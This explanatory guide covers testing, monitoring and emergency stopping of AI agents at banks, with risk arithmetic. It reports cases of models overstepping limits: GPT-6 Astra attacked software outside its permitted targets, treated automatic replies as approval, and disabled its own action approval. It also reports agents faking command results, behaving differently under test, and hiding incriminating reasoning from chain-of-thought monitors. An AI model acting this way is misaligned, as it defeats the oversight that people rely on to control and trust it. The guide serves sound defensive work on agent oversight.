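Agents can also fail on long tasks without any pressure to break rules. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending-machine business. Even the models that usually made a profit had some runs that went badly wrong, for example after they misread a delivery schedule. An average profit would hide those runs, so a bank should also look at the worst runs.

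### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that drew on earlier incidents. The model had to complete a simulated security exercise in which it was allowed to attack only certain targets. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

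According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on outside software.

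Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking first only makes an agent safer if it then waits for a real decision, so a bank should test what its agent does with a vague answer, an out-of-office message or no answer at all.

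By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which draws on the company's own tests, rates Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that in one OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra turned off the requirement for each action to be approved, then scheduled an automated job.

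Both results can be right because the tests differed. OpenAI simulated a large number of tasks, and Astra drew serious flags in about 0.06% of them. AISI used a security exercise based on a failure that had already happened, and Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs. A bank that knows only one of these figures could misjudge whether the newer model is safer, and neither figure is an estimate for an agent that pays invoices.

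### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the payment agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the bank would need 30,000 clean runs.

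The agent's true rate of misbehavior may be far below the 1% limit, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A bank can also easily miss a serious problem in that many runs. If an agent misbehaved as often as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, the bank would have an 83% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 300 runs, but could then expect about six serious cases a day if the agent handled 10,000 tasks daily.

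AISI's percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though larger totals fit too. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, with no incidents, the same formula would still allow a true rate of about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate.

With one failure in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. Rewriting the agent's instructions after each failure and repeating the test until it passes makes a clean result weak evidence. Suppose a bank tries 20 versions, all with a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The bank will then launch that version believing it is better than the others. To avoid this, the bank should set aside scenarios that nobody uses while adjusting the agent, and run the final version on those.

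The formula also fails if the runs are not independent. If the bank repeats ten scenarios 30 times each, it has 300 runs, but it may learn little more about untried scenarios than it would from ten runs. An agent that misreads a rule on one day in 100 would have a 97% chance of passing a three-day test without a mistake, however many payments it handled.

### When the test differs from the job

Even with perfect independence, the 3/n limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose an agent never fails on ordinary payments but fails on 5% of those it can't complete by a permitted route. If three of 300 test payments are of this kind, there is an 86% chance that the test will show no failures. At the end of the month, 3,000 of a day's 10,000 payments may be blocked, and the agent will then fail about 150 times, more than the 100 the bank believed it had ruled out.

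A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30 of the 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves at work, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit.

Models sometimes recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several models mentioned being tested without prompting, and the newest Claude models did so most often. The researchers had access to the written reasoning of only some models, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

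Believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. The Claude models that entered three real organisations did so while assuming they were in a simulation. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, so the 29.2% could be too high or too low as a guide to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

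More realistic tests help. AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting a model would work in, and a bank can do something similar with old payment records, real software and ordinary clutter such as half-finished e-mails. The bank can also compare how often the agent does harmless things in tests and in real work. If it asks for help in 4% of test tasks but only 1% of real ones, something differs between the two settings, and the bank should find out what before it relies on the test.

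### From simulation to small live limits

No single test can deal with all these problems, so a bank should increase an agent's authority in stages.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Acts freely on copies of the bank's systems, with invented customers | Results for every altered condition; no unexplained serious failure; a clean result on scenarios held back from development |
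| Shadow running | Receives real tasks, while software records its actions and carries out none of them | Staff have explained each important difference between the agent's choices and their own, over a period that includes a busy one |
| Small live limits | Handles real money in small amounts, by routes the bank can reverse | Enough clean tasks for the next volume; overseers have caught planted errors; staff have stopped the agent in a drill |

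The bank should test the worst cases in the simulation, because creating them with real customers would be reckless. For example, it can safely leave a powerful login where the agent can find it, or tell the agent that the compliance team has gone home.

Shadow running shows how the agent handles real customers' replies and the bank's untidy data, but the agent's actions have no effect. If the agent tries to resend a payment, the bank can't see what the agent would have done had the payment failed again. Shortcuts often appear after a failed second attempt, so shadow running will miss some of them. The agent may also notice that balances never change. When the agent and the staff disagree, the staff are not always right. An agent that waits until twenty past the hour may have noticed something they missed.

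In a live trial with small limits, the agent's actions have real consequences, but the possible losses are small. If the agent can make 50 payments a day of up to $100 each, the bank can lose at most $5,000 a day, provided the software enforces both limits. In Project Vend, a similarly small trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, a Claude model ran a shop in the company's office for about a month. It lost money, and for a while it gave customers the details of a payment account it had made up. The sums were small, but the same mistake by an agent that collects loan repayments would be serious.

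The 3/n limit gives a rough guide to how fast the bank can increase the volume:

Largest daily volume = failures a day the bank can bear × clean tasks so far ÷ 3

If the bank can bear ten failures a day, 300 clean payments would be enough to allow 1,000 payments a day, and 3,000 would be enough to allow 10,000. The first 300 take six working days at 50 a day, and the other 2,700 take less than three more at 1,000 a day. Under the formula, the bank could therefore go from 50 payments a day to 10,000 in about nine working days, which might not include a month end, system outage or public holiday. The bank should set a minimum time for each stage as well as a minimum number of tasks, and keep a cap on total losses in case one bad sub-goal affects many payments at once.

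Slow release means that staff have to do the work themselves throughout shadow running and, if the agent is good at catching fraud, that customers go without that protection for longer. This is a reason to move faster with agents whose actions are easy to reverse. An agent that drafts fraud rules could reasonably skip most of the live stage if analysts check and approve every rule before it takes effect.

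### What to ask for, and what to test again

A supervisor can learn very little from a pass rate alone. The test plan is more useful, provided it is dated before the runs began and its definition of failure covers how the agent reached its goal. If the payment agent clears its queue by using a borrowed login, for example, that should count as a failure. The supervisor should also ask for the results under each condition, the number of versions the firm tried before one passed, and an explanation of how the test tasks differ from real ones.

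It also helps to read the full records of a few successful runs, chosen at random. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, and some successful runs at a bank may also hide a forbidden shortcut. Full records can also expose faults in the test itself. In AISI's later simulated company network, Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave models an easier way in than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

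The Zero Energy results are also a good reason to retest an agent when its model changes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, although AISI had disabled their safeguards and no security team was defending the network. The typical time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A bank that had used Sol to test whether an agent could break out of its permitted systems could not rely on the result after switching to Astra. If the bank then used GPT-6 Astra's times to decide how quickly its staff must respond, they could have much less time after an upgrade to GPT-6.2 Astra.

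| Change | Least the firm should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole simulation, a period of shadow running, and a return to small live limits |
| New tool or login | Every condition with the new access available, then low limits on the actions it makes possible |
| New prompt, or a change to how the agent stores or summarises its memory | Conflicts and missing instructions, in runs as long as the real task, with some new scenarios |
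| New agents working alongside it | Tests of the agents together, including one that gives bad advice |

Small changes to a prompt deserve more attention than they usually get. In the experiments on goal drift, GPT-5-mini's success depended on one detail in the prompt about its budget, which an employee editing the prompt might well have deleted as obvious.

Suppliers may update a model every few weeks, and a full retest after each update could leave a firm permanently testing. Firms can reduce this burden with a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice of any change. For minor changes, a standard set of 300 runs is a reasonable compromise if the firm understands its limits. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, the set has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure, but if it fails on 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 0.1%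 failure rate means ten failures a day, so the firm should lower the agent's live limits for a while after any update, even when all 300 runs are clean.

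## Warning signs while an agent is running

An agent that has passed all its tests can still fail several times a day when it handles a full workload, and the bank has to notice those failures while the agent is working. OpenAI's staff saw some of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but let the work continue. A bank will do better if it decides in advance what each sign might mean, which record would show it and how staff should respond.

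### Eight signs, and what else could explain them

| Sign | Record that shows it | Innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens data or tools its task does not need | Each system's access log, compared with the agent's inventory entry | A table it needs sits in the same database as customers' home addresses | Remove the access and check what else it opened |
| It asks for wider permissions | Requests to the login system, including refused ones | The bank gave it a task that its login cannot complete | Somebody who doesn't answer for the target decides, for one task only |
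| It launches new sub-agents | A list of running agents, with the parent of each | The queue is longer than usual | Check their permissions and shared limits before allowing more |
| It pursues a sub-goal missing from the approved plan | The plan, compared with the actions it took | It had a good idea, such as resending at twenty past the hour | Hold any irreversible step and ask the overseer |
| Its actions cluster just below a limit | Amounts, with running totals by payee and purpose | Some suppliers keep their invoices under customers' approval limits | Add up related payments and hold the next one |
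| Its results are too good for the known method | Output per hour, compared with what the permitted route can carry | Today's cases were easy | Trace a few successes from start to finish |
| Its account of success differs from the outcome | Its final report, compared with the ledger or the recipient's records | The ledger updates overnight | Check again after the update, then call some of the customers |
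| It keeps trying after a refusal | Refused and failed requests | A connection dropped, and the software retries automatically | Allow a few identical retries, and pause the agent if it changes route |

The bank can check for two of these signs with simple arithmetic. The usual payment route accepts 100 payments an hour, so a payment agent that starts at 9 am can resend at most 200 by 11 am. If it has resent all 380 timed-out payments by then, it has used another route, and the bank can raise the alarm before it knows which one. For amounts near a limit, the bank can compare the agent's payments with those the bank made in the past. If 1% of supplier payments used to fall between $9,000 and $10,000, and 6% of the agent's do, somebody should add up what each supplier received.

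After a refusal, what an agent tries next matters more than how often it tries. An agent that is refused a payment and sends the same request ten times has probably hit a network fault. But if it looks for another login and then asks a second agent to make the payment, it is trying to get around the refusal.

Any one sign will usually be harmless, but several in the same run deserve much more attention. If three signs each appear independently in 5% of harmless runs, all three will appear together in only one harmless run in 8,000. Real signs are less independent than this. For example, a long queue of tasks might give an agent good reason to launch sub-agents, ask for more access and produce unusually high output.

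Some of the tools banks already use to monitor staff for fraud will work on agents. But these tools often start with who gained from a payment, and no dishonest employee gained when the refund agent split its refunds. The final FSB guidance advises firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports. So a bank should also look for odd behaviour that benefits nobody.

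### What the firm has to log

The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests recording the data and tools an agent uses, its reasoning wherever it decides something on its own, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. To see all eight signs, a firm also has to record the agent's instructions and permissions, and every change to them.

The firm needs a record of the instructions as the model received them, with the exact text at each step. In Chen's experiment, agents broke rules after a summary had left those rules out. A log of only the official instructions would have shown the rule still in force when the agent broke it, and an investigator would have blamed the model for ignoring a rule it no longer had.

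A record of tool calls should cover what the agent requested, what came back, the time and the login used. It has to include refused requests, because otherwise the last sign in the table would not appear in it. The system that receives the requests should write this record. The agent's own record is not enough, since some of OpenAI's agents faked the results of their commands.

Intermediate decisions include the first plan, each revision and the reason the agent gave for it. Permissions need two entries, one for what the agent could use at the time and one for what it did use. The FSB draft also recommends systems that grant and withdraw agents' permissions in real time, so a list of permissions may be out of date a day later.

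Information about the final state has to come from a source other than the agent, such as the ledger or the receiving bank. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper that does not set policy, asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. The refund agent's payments were all permitted, and only comparing them with the evidence for each complaint would have revealed the problem.

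To catch omissions, such as the payment agent's failure to lift its hold at noon, the bank has to give its software a schedule of expected events and have it raise an alert when one doesn't happen on time.

Storing all this costs little. At 20 kilobytes an action, 100,000 actions a day come to about 2 gigabytes, or 730 gigabytes a year. Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder, because full logs contain customers' private details that a thief would value. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest breach, and a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to search.

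### Ten bad actions in 100,000

Suppose a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten of them are out of bounds. A detector catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990), so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

This is a fairly good detector. An alert raises the chance that an action is bad about ninetyfold, from one in 10,000 to roughly 0.9%. But good actions are so much more common than bad ones that even a small error rate makes most alerts false. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 good actions.

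Reviewing 1,009 alerts a day at three minutes each takes about 50 staff-hours, so a bank needs ten people if each can review carefully for five hours a day. A bank that assigns only two should expect them to start closing alerts unread, including some of the nine real ones.

Ranking alerts by consequence greatly reduces the workload. Suppose 4,000 of the day's actions are large or hard to reverse, and these include six of the ten bad ones, with an average loss of $8,000. The other four bad actions lose $100 each. The detector raises about 45 alerts on the 4,000 actions, and five or six of them are real. Reviewing only those alerts takes just over two hours and covers $43,200 of expected losses, compared with $43,560 for reviewing all 1,009. The bank can check a random sample of the remaining alerts.

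The alternative is a second check on every alert. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and clears 95% of the false ones, staff see about eight real alerts and 50 false ones. A second check that makes many of the same mistakes as the first might clear only half of the false alerts.

| Method | Real alerts that staff see | False alerts | Staff-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 9 | 1,000 | 50 |
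| Review alerts on large or irreversible actions | 5.4 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Second check with different weaknesses | 8.1 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Second check with similar weaknesses | 8.1 | 500 | 25 |

Like approval limits, the ranking should use the running total for a customer or purpose. If it used individual amounts, the refund agent's £40 payments would rank near the bottom.

Counting alerts per run can also reveal a bad strategy made of small steps. If the 100,000 actions belong to 500 runs of 200 actions each, a run will produce two false alerts on average, and 87% of runs will produce at least one. If staff open only the runs with six or more alerts, they will open about eight innocent runs a day. A run that contains all ten bad actions would produce about eleven alerts and stand out. But if the ten bad actions occur in ten different runs, this method will miss nearly all of them. These figures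 also assume that false alerts are independent, whereas a detector that wrongly flags one of a supplier's invoices will probably flag the next one too.

### AI that monitors other AI

Reading all 100,000 actions at three minutes each would take 1,000 people. Fixed rules can check amounts and logins at that volume, but checking whether a customer's e-mail supports a refund takes a language model, which can do it within seconds. The FSB draft uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for one version of this, in which AI monitors the agents and people respond to its alerts.

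Finance already has systems on this scale. The fraud agent in the FSB's case study runs on infrastructure that monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to The Asian Banker. The same article reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge". Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has monitored all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and its system alerts people who can stop that work. It has extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra, and says this takes significant computing power.

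The main objection is that the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent or another monitor. Suppose a bank runs two monitors and each misses 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action 1% of the time. At ten bad actions a day, about 25 would go undetected in a year of 250 working days. If the two monitors make identical mistakes, 250 would go undetected, the same as with one monitor. Two monitors with unrelated mistakes also create more work for the bank, because they raise almost twice as many false alarms as one.

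Monitors are likely to make the same mistakes if they run on the same model or read the same material. A fraudster's e-mail that leads the agent to change an account number may also mislead a monitor that reads it. One remedy is to show one of the monitors only the payee, the amount and the fact that the account is new, not the e-mail. That monitor will raise more false alarms because it lacks the context, but the e-mail cannot influence it. The FSB draft similarly advises that comparing models' performance is most useful when the second model relies on different data or methods.

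The bank can measure the monitor's blind spots by planting bad actions, as it does to test its overseers. Some of these should come with a plausible written excuse. The bank should count the results separately for each kind of bad action, because a monitor that catches 90% on average might catch every action of nine kinds and none of the tenth.

Monitors can also influence the people who check their alerts. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB from a British company that sells AI assurance, recommends that reviewers in critical cases form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, so a bank might do it only for the highest-ranked alerts.

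AI monitors are worth having because, realistically, nobody would otherwise check most of an agent's actions. But the monitors don't replace hard limits in the payment software.

### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and results alone. In the Hugging Face case, METR learned from the written reasoning that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, which the network records could not have shown.

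This evidence has become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described at its release as its most capable broadly deployed model to date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. The accompanying system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

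OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The findings therefore don't establish that Astra routinely conceals what it is doing, but they show that a monitor that depends on the written reasoning could fail when a bank most needs it.

A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning may miss more violations after a firm upgrades the model. Suppose a bank's old agent breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the violation appears in its reasoning in 80 of them. The new agent breaks the rule just as often, but the violation appears in its reasoning in only 40 runs. The monitor will report half as many violations, and the bank will think the upgrade made its agent safer. To check, the bank has to compare outcomes in the ledger before and after the upgrade.

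The same doubt applies to the OpenAI simulation in which Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. If those flags depended even partly on written reasoning, some of the difference could reflect what Astra writes down rather than what it does. OpenAI's system card acknowledges a similar limit in its measure of how often Astra thinks about being graded or monitored, which counts only thoughts that appear in its written reasoning.

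Later models' reasoning could be even harder to read. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other developers taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

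For now, a bank should treat suspicious reasoning as good grounds to pause an agent, but clean reasoning as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. It should also find out whether its provider supplies the reasoning itself or only a summary. OpenAI has added test results on this point to the system cards of several older models, and has released data and code that let other developers run the tests. A bank can therefore ask any provider for comparable figures, although some of the tests use data that OpenAI has not released.

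### Early signs at the level of the firm

Some warning signs, such as steadily growing permissions, appear only when somebody looks across all of a firm's agents. If each of 300 agents gains a permission every two months and loses none, the firm will have added 1,800 in a year, each perhaps for a sensible reason. A list of permissions that no agent has used in the past month shows what the firm could remove. EthicAI warns that approval can turn into a "stale label" when teams reuse an approved agent for other jobs. The list of permissions won't reveal this, since the agent may do a new job with its old access, so the firm should also compare the agent's recent tasks with its approved purpose.

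Unexplained overrides deserve attention, whether staff are overruling the agent or dismissing alerts about it. The FSB draft suggests that firms investigate frequent overrides because they may reveal a widespread mismatch between what the agent does and what the firm wants. The cause may simply be a cautious new employee. It is more worrying if one manager closes alerts without giving a reason in the last two days of every month, when the team has a target to meet.

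A lack of reported near-misses can also be a warning sign. In the example above, the detector produces nine true alerts a day, or about 190 in a month of 21 working days. If the firm's incident register for that month is empty, staff are either finding problems without recording them or closing alerts without finding the problems. The draft encourages firms to share near-misses through secure industry channels, but firms will not do this if a supervisor treats the one with the most reports as the worst.

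A firm may also fail to notice that its provider has changed the model. A contract can require notice, and software can log the model version with every reply, but neither helps if the provider makes a change without updating the version number. A shift in the agent's harmless habits may then be the first clue. Suppose the agent normally asks for help in 4% of tasks and a model change halves that rate. At 1,000 tasks a day, requests fall from about 40 to 20, well outside the usual daily variation of about six either way. At 50 tasks a day, they fall from two to one, and the firm would need more than two weeks of data to be equally sure. A small firm can detect the change sooner by running a fixed set of practice tasks every night.

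### What to watch by the minute and what supervisors can collect

Refused requests, new logins, new sub-agents, running totals and missing events all need attention within minutes, because a payment may soon be impossible to reverse and a check at the end of the task may come too late. JPMorgan has planned agents that work alone for hours, according to The Asian Banker, although the bank's chief analytics officer considers longer-running agents not yet ready because of security concerns. The FSB draft recommends that people other than an agent's designers monitor it, and that firms set thresholds in advance for what is acceptable and what needs investigation.

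A supervisor cannot practically watch agents at this speed. If 50 banks each forwarded 1,000 false alarms a day, the supervisor would receive 50,000. It can instead ask for monthly figures that show whether the banks' own monitoring works.

Such figures were scarce a year ago. In October 2025 the FSB found that authorities' monitoring of AI was at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard categories, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. The indicators it suggested include the share of AI models in firms' model inventories, supervisory findings on validation and the extent of human oversight in automated systems, as A-Team Insight reports. These are useful for AI in general, but the share of AI models doesn't reveal how much money an agent can move. For agents, a supervisor could add these:

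| Monthly figure | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|
| Permissions held and permissions used, by agent | The first number rises and the second doesn't |
| Share of planted bad actions caught, by type | Any type with a rate near zero |
| Time from alert to decision, including the slowest 5% | The slowest decisions come after the bank can no longer recall a payment |
| Overrides and closed alerts with no reason given | They cluster in one team or before a deadline |
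| Near-misses reported, compared with confirmed alerts | Many confirmed alerts and almost no reports |
| Provider changes, and how the firm learned of each | The firm learned of one from customers |

Comparisons between firms will be unreliable until all firms count agents' actions in the same way. One bank may treat a payment as a single action, while another counts the 30 database searches that led to it. Until then, a supervisor will learn more from monthly changes in a firm's own figures than from comparing firms.

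After an incident, the supervisor should ask for the full record of the run, not just a summary. It should also ask for the agent's permissions at the time, every alert and what staff did about it, and evidence of the final state from a source outside the agent. The FSB has promoted FIRE, a standard format for incident reports, which A-Team Insight notes could cover attacks on AI systems.

A supervisor can test beforehand whether a firm could produce such a record. The supervisor, rather than the firm, should choose a routine payment from two months ago, so that the firm can't prepare an example. It then asks which instructions the agent had, which login it used, what it considered before paying and who is accountable for payments of that kind. EthicAI argues that a firm should be able to answer the last question within minutes. The others might reasonably take a day.

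## Stopping an agent and repairing what it did

Suppose a monitor at the invented bank raises an alert at 2 pm. The payment agent is using the maintenance login to send payments by the instant route, and it has launched three sub-agents to help. Some of the 120 payments with wrong account details have reached strangers, some are on their way and others are still waiting. If somebody only closes the agent's program, the sub-agents may carry on, and nobody will know which payees have received their money.

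A safer intervention follows a fixed order:

1. Somebody with the right to do so orders the stop.
2. The bank's systems refuse the agent's logins.
3. Staff halt its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued payments.
4. They copy the records before anything overwrites them.
5. They finish or reverse the half-done work.
6. They reconcile the accounts with sources outside the agent.
7. The agent restarts with less authority.

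### Who may order the stop

Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports on a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, *The Law of Stop*, which analysed 1,213 AI incidents. About 80% had no usable stop, and in four out of five of those cases (nearly 780 incidents) the missing element was legal rather than technical. The incidents cover AI of all kinds, so the share for banks' agents could be quite different. A bank can easily fix this legal gap by writing down who may stop which agent at any hour. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that financial regulation has long required firms to name people responsible for their automated systems.

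The overseer on duty shouldn't need permission from the manager whose target depends on the agent. Nor should the overseer have to be sure that something is wrong. If p is the chance that an alert is real, B the loss that a justified stop would prevent and C the cost of a needless one, stopping is worthwhile when:

p > C / (B + C)

If a needless stop costs $2,000 in late payments and a justified one prevents a $38,000 loss, the overseer should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Near that threshold, 19 in 20 stops will be needless even though the overseer was right to order all of them, so a bank that reprimands people for needless stops will teach them to wait when they should stop the agent.

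Just under 1% of the detector's alerts in the monitoring example were right, so stopping the agent completely after each one would be wasteful. But slowing the agent until somebody has checked the alert might cost $150 and, if the alert is right, prevent $30,000 of losses. At those figures, slowing the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alert is right is above 0.5%.

### Cutting access and holding the queue

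Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that stopping an agent's processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. For the payment agent, the payment system should therefore refuse both the agent's login and the maintenance login.

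Withdrawing a login does not always end an open session. Many systems give a program a temporary pass, called a token, and accept it until it expires. If the tokens last an hour and the payment system doesn't check whether the bank has withdrawn them, the agent could keep making payments for up to an hour after the stop. The sub-agents may hold their own tokens, so staff need the list of running agents and which agent started each one. They should also replace any other passwords and keys that the agents could have read.

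Gulf News adds that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, and that a dashboard showing no activity can hide this. Staff therefore also have to hold the payment queue. Deleting the queue would be quicker, but it would also remove legitimate payments and the evidence of the agent's planned next steps.

The evidence includes the agent's memory, its notes to sub-agents and the exact text the model last received. Technology teams often fix a faulty program by restarting it on a clean machine, which can erase all of this. But copying the records should never delay cutting off the agent's access, since the agent can do more harm in the meantime.

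### Finishing, reversing and reconciling

At ten past two, the 120 payments might stand as follows.

| State | Payments | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 50 | Hold them until the customer confirms the account details |
| Sent, with no reply from the receiving bank | 10 | Ask that bank what happened, and don't resend in the meantime |
| Received | 60 | Check each account, and ask for the money back where it is wrong |

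The ten payments without a reply are the easiest to make worse. If six of them have arrived and staff resend all ten, six payees will be paid twice. A bank can prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject a second payment with the same one. Staff who take over from the agent have to resend each payment under its original reference.

Reversing an action doesn't always undo its effects. A payee may have spent the money, and a customer who has read "your rent has arrived" may have told the landlord. The agent may also have saved the wrong account details in the customer's file. If staff recover this month's rent but don't correct the file, next month's rent will go to the same wrong account.

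Staff then reconcile the agent's log with the bank's ledger and the receiving banks' records. If the log lists 70 outgoing payments and the ledger shows 72, a sub-agent may have made the other two, or the agent may have used a login that nobody has found yet. Until staff know the cause, they can't be sure that the stop worked. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper calls the aim "trusted recovery", meaning that a firm restores a service with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records. A payment system that is running again but has two unexplained payments does not meet that standard.

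The agent should restart with a fresh record, because the goal-drift experiments showed that even a better model may continue a predecessor's mistakes when it starts from the earlier run's record. It should also go back to small live limits, without the maintenance login or the instant route. The overseer can order a stop alone, but a restart should need approval from a second person who has seen the reconciliation, because the pressure to clear the backlog will be greater than it was before the stop.

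### When a full stop is the wrong choice

| Response | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Staff don't know how the agent got its access, or its actions are irreversible | Work stops halfway, and other services may depend on it |
| Removing selected permissions | The fault involves one known tool or login | The agent finds another route to the same result |
| Slower operation | The alert is doubtful and each action is small | Harm continues at a lower rate |
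| Handover to staff | The work is urgent and people can still do it | Staff inherit a task they don't understand, and too much of it |

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues for revoking an agent's access to one system without touching anything else. A large organisation may run thousands of connected models and services, and shutting them all down because of one agent could do more damage than the agent did. This is a good argument against a single switch for the whole firm, but a weaker one against fully stopping the one agent, because selective removal works only if the firm knows every route the agent has. After OpenAI closed specific holes in its package store in July, agents were back on the internet within two days.

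Stopping an agent abruptly can cause a loss. Suppose a trading agent has to buy $50 million of shares and protect them against a market fall by selling index futures of the same value. It has bought all the shares but sold only $20 million of futures when somebody presses the switch. The firm now has $30 million of unprotected shares, and a 4% fall would cost it $1.2 million. If the switch also cancels the agent's unfilled futures orders, those orders can no longer protect the remaining shares.

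For this kind of work, the firm needs an intermediate setting in which the software accepts only orders that reduce the firm's exposure. The software has to calculate exposure from the broker's records, since the agent's own record of its positions may be wrong. A trader can then complete the hedge or sell the shares. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members at the February meeting similarly questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions.

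The decision to stop may also come from outside the firm. A US bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. A security executive quoted in the article warns that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt firms' work overnight. A bank whose agent runs on that model would have no chance to finish a hedge first. The bank can prepare by having the software around the agent record each step before the agent takes it, so that a person or another model can see where the work stopped.

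### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure to stop trading software in time happened long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in an incident that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was preparing its order-routing system for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the days before the launch, a technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on. The old function was meant to send out small orders until it had filled a customer's larger order. But in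 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already traded, so the function would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

From about 8 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders now triggered it there as well.

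By the time the orders stopped, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight still had to get rid of these positions after the orders stopped, and some of its loss depended on the prices it got. The average loss of about $10 million a minute is therefore only a rough guide to what an earlier stop would have saved.

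Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up. The limit might have helped, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.

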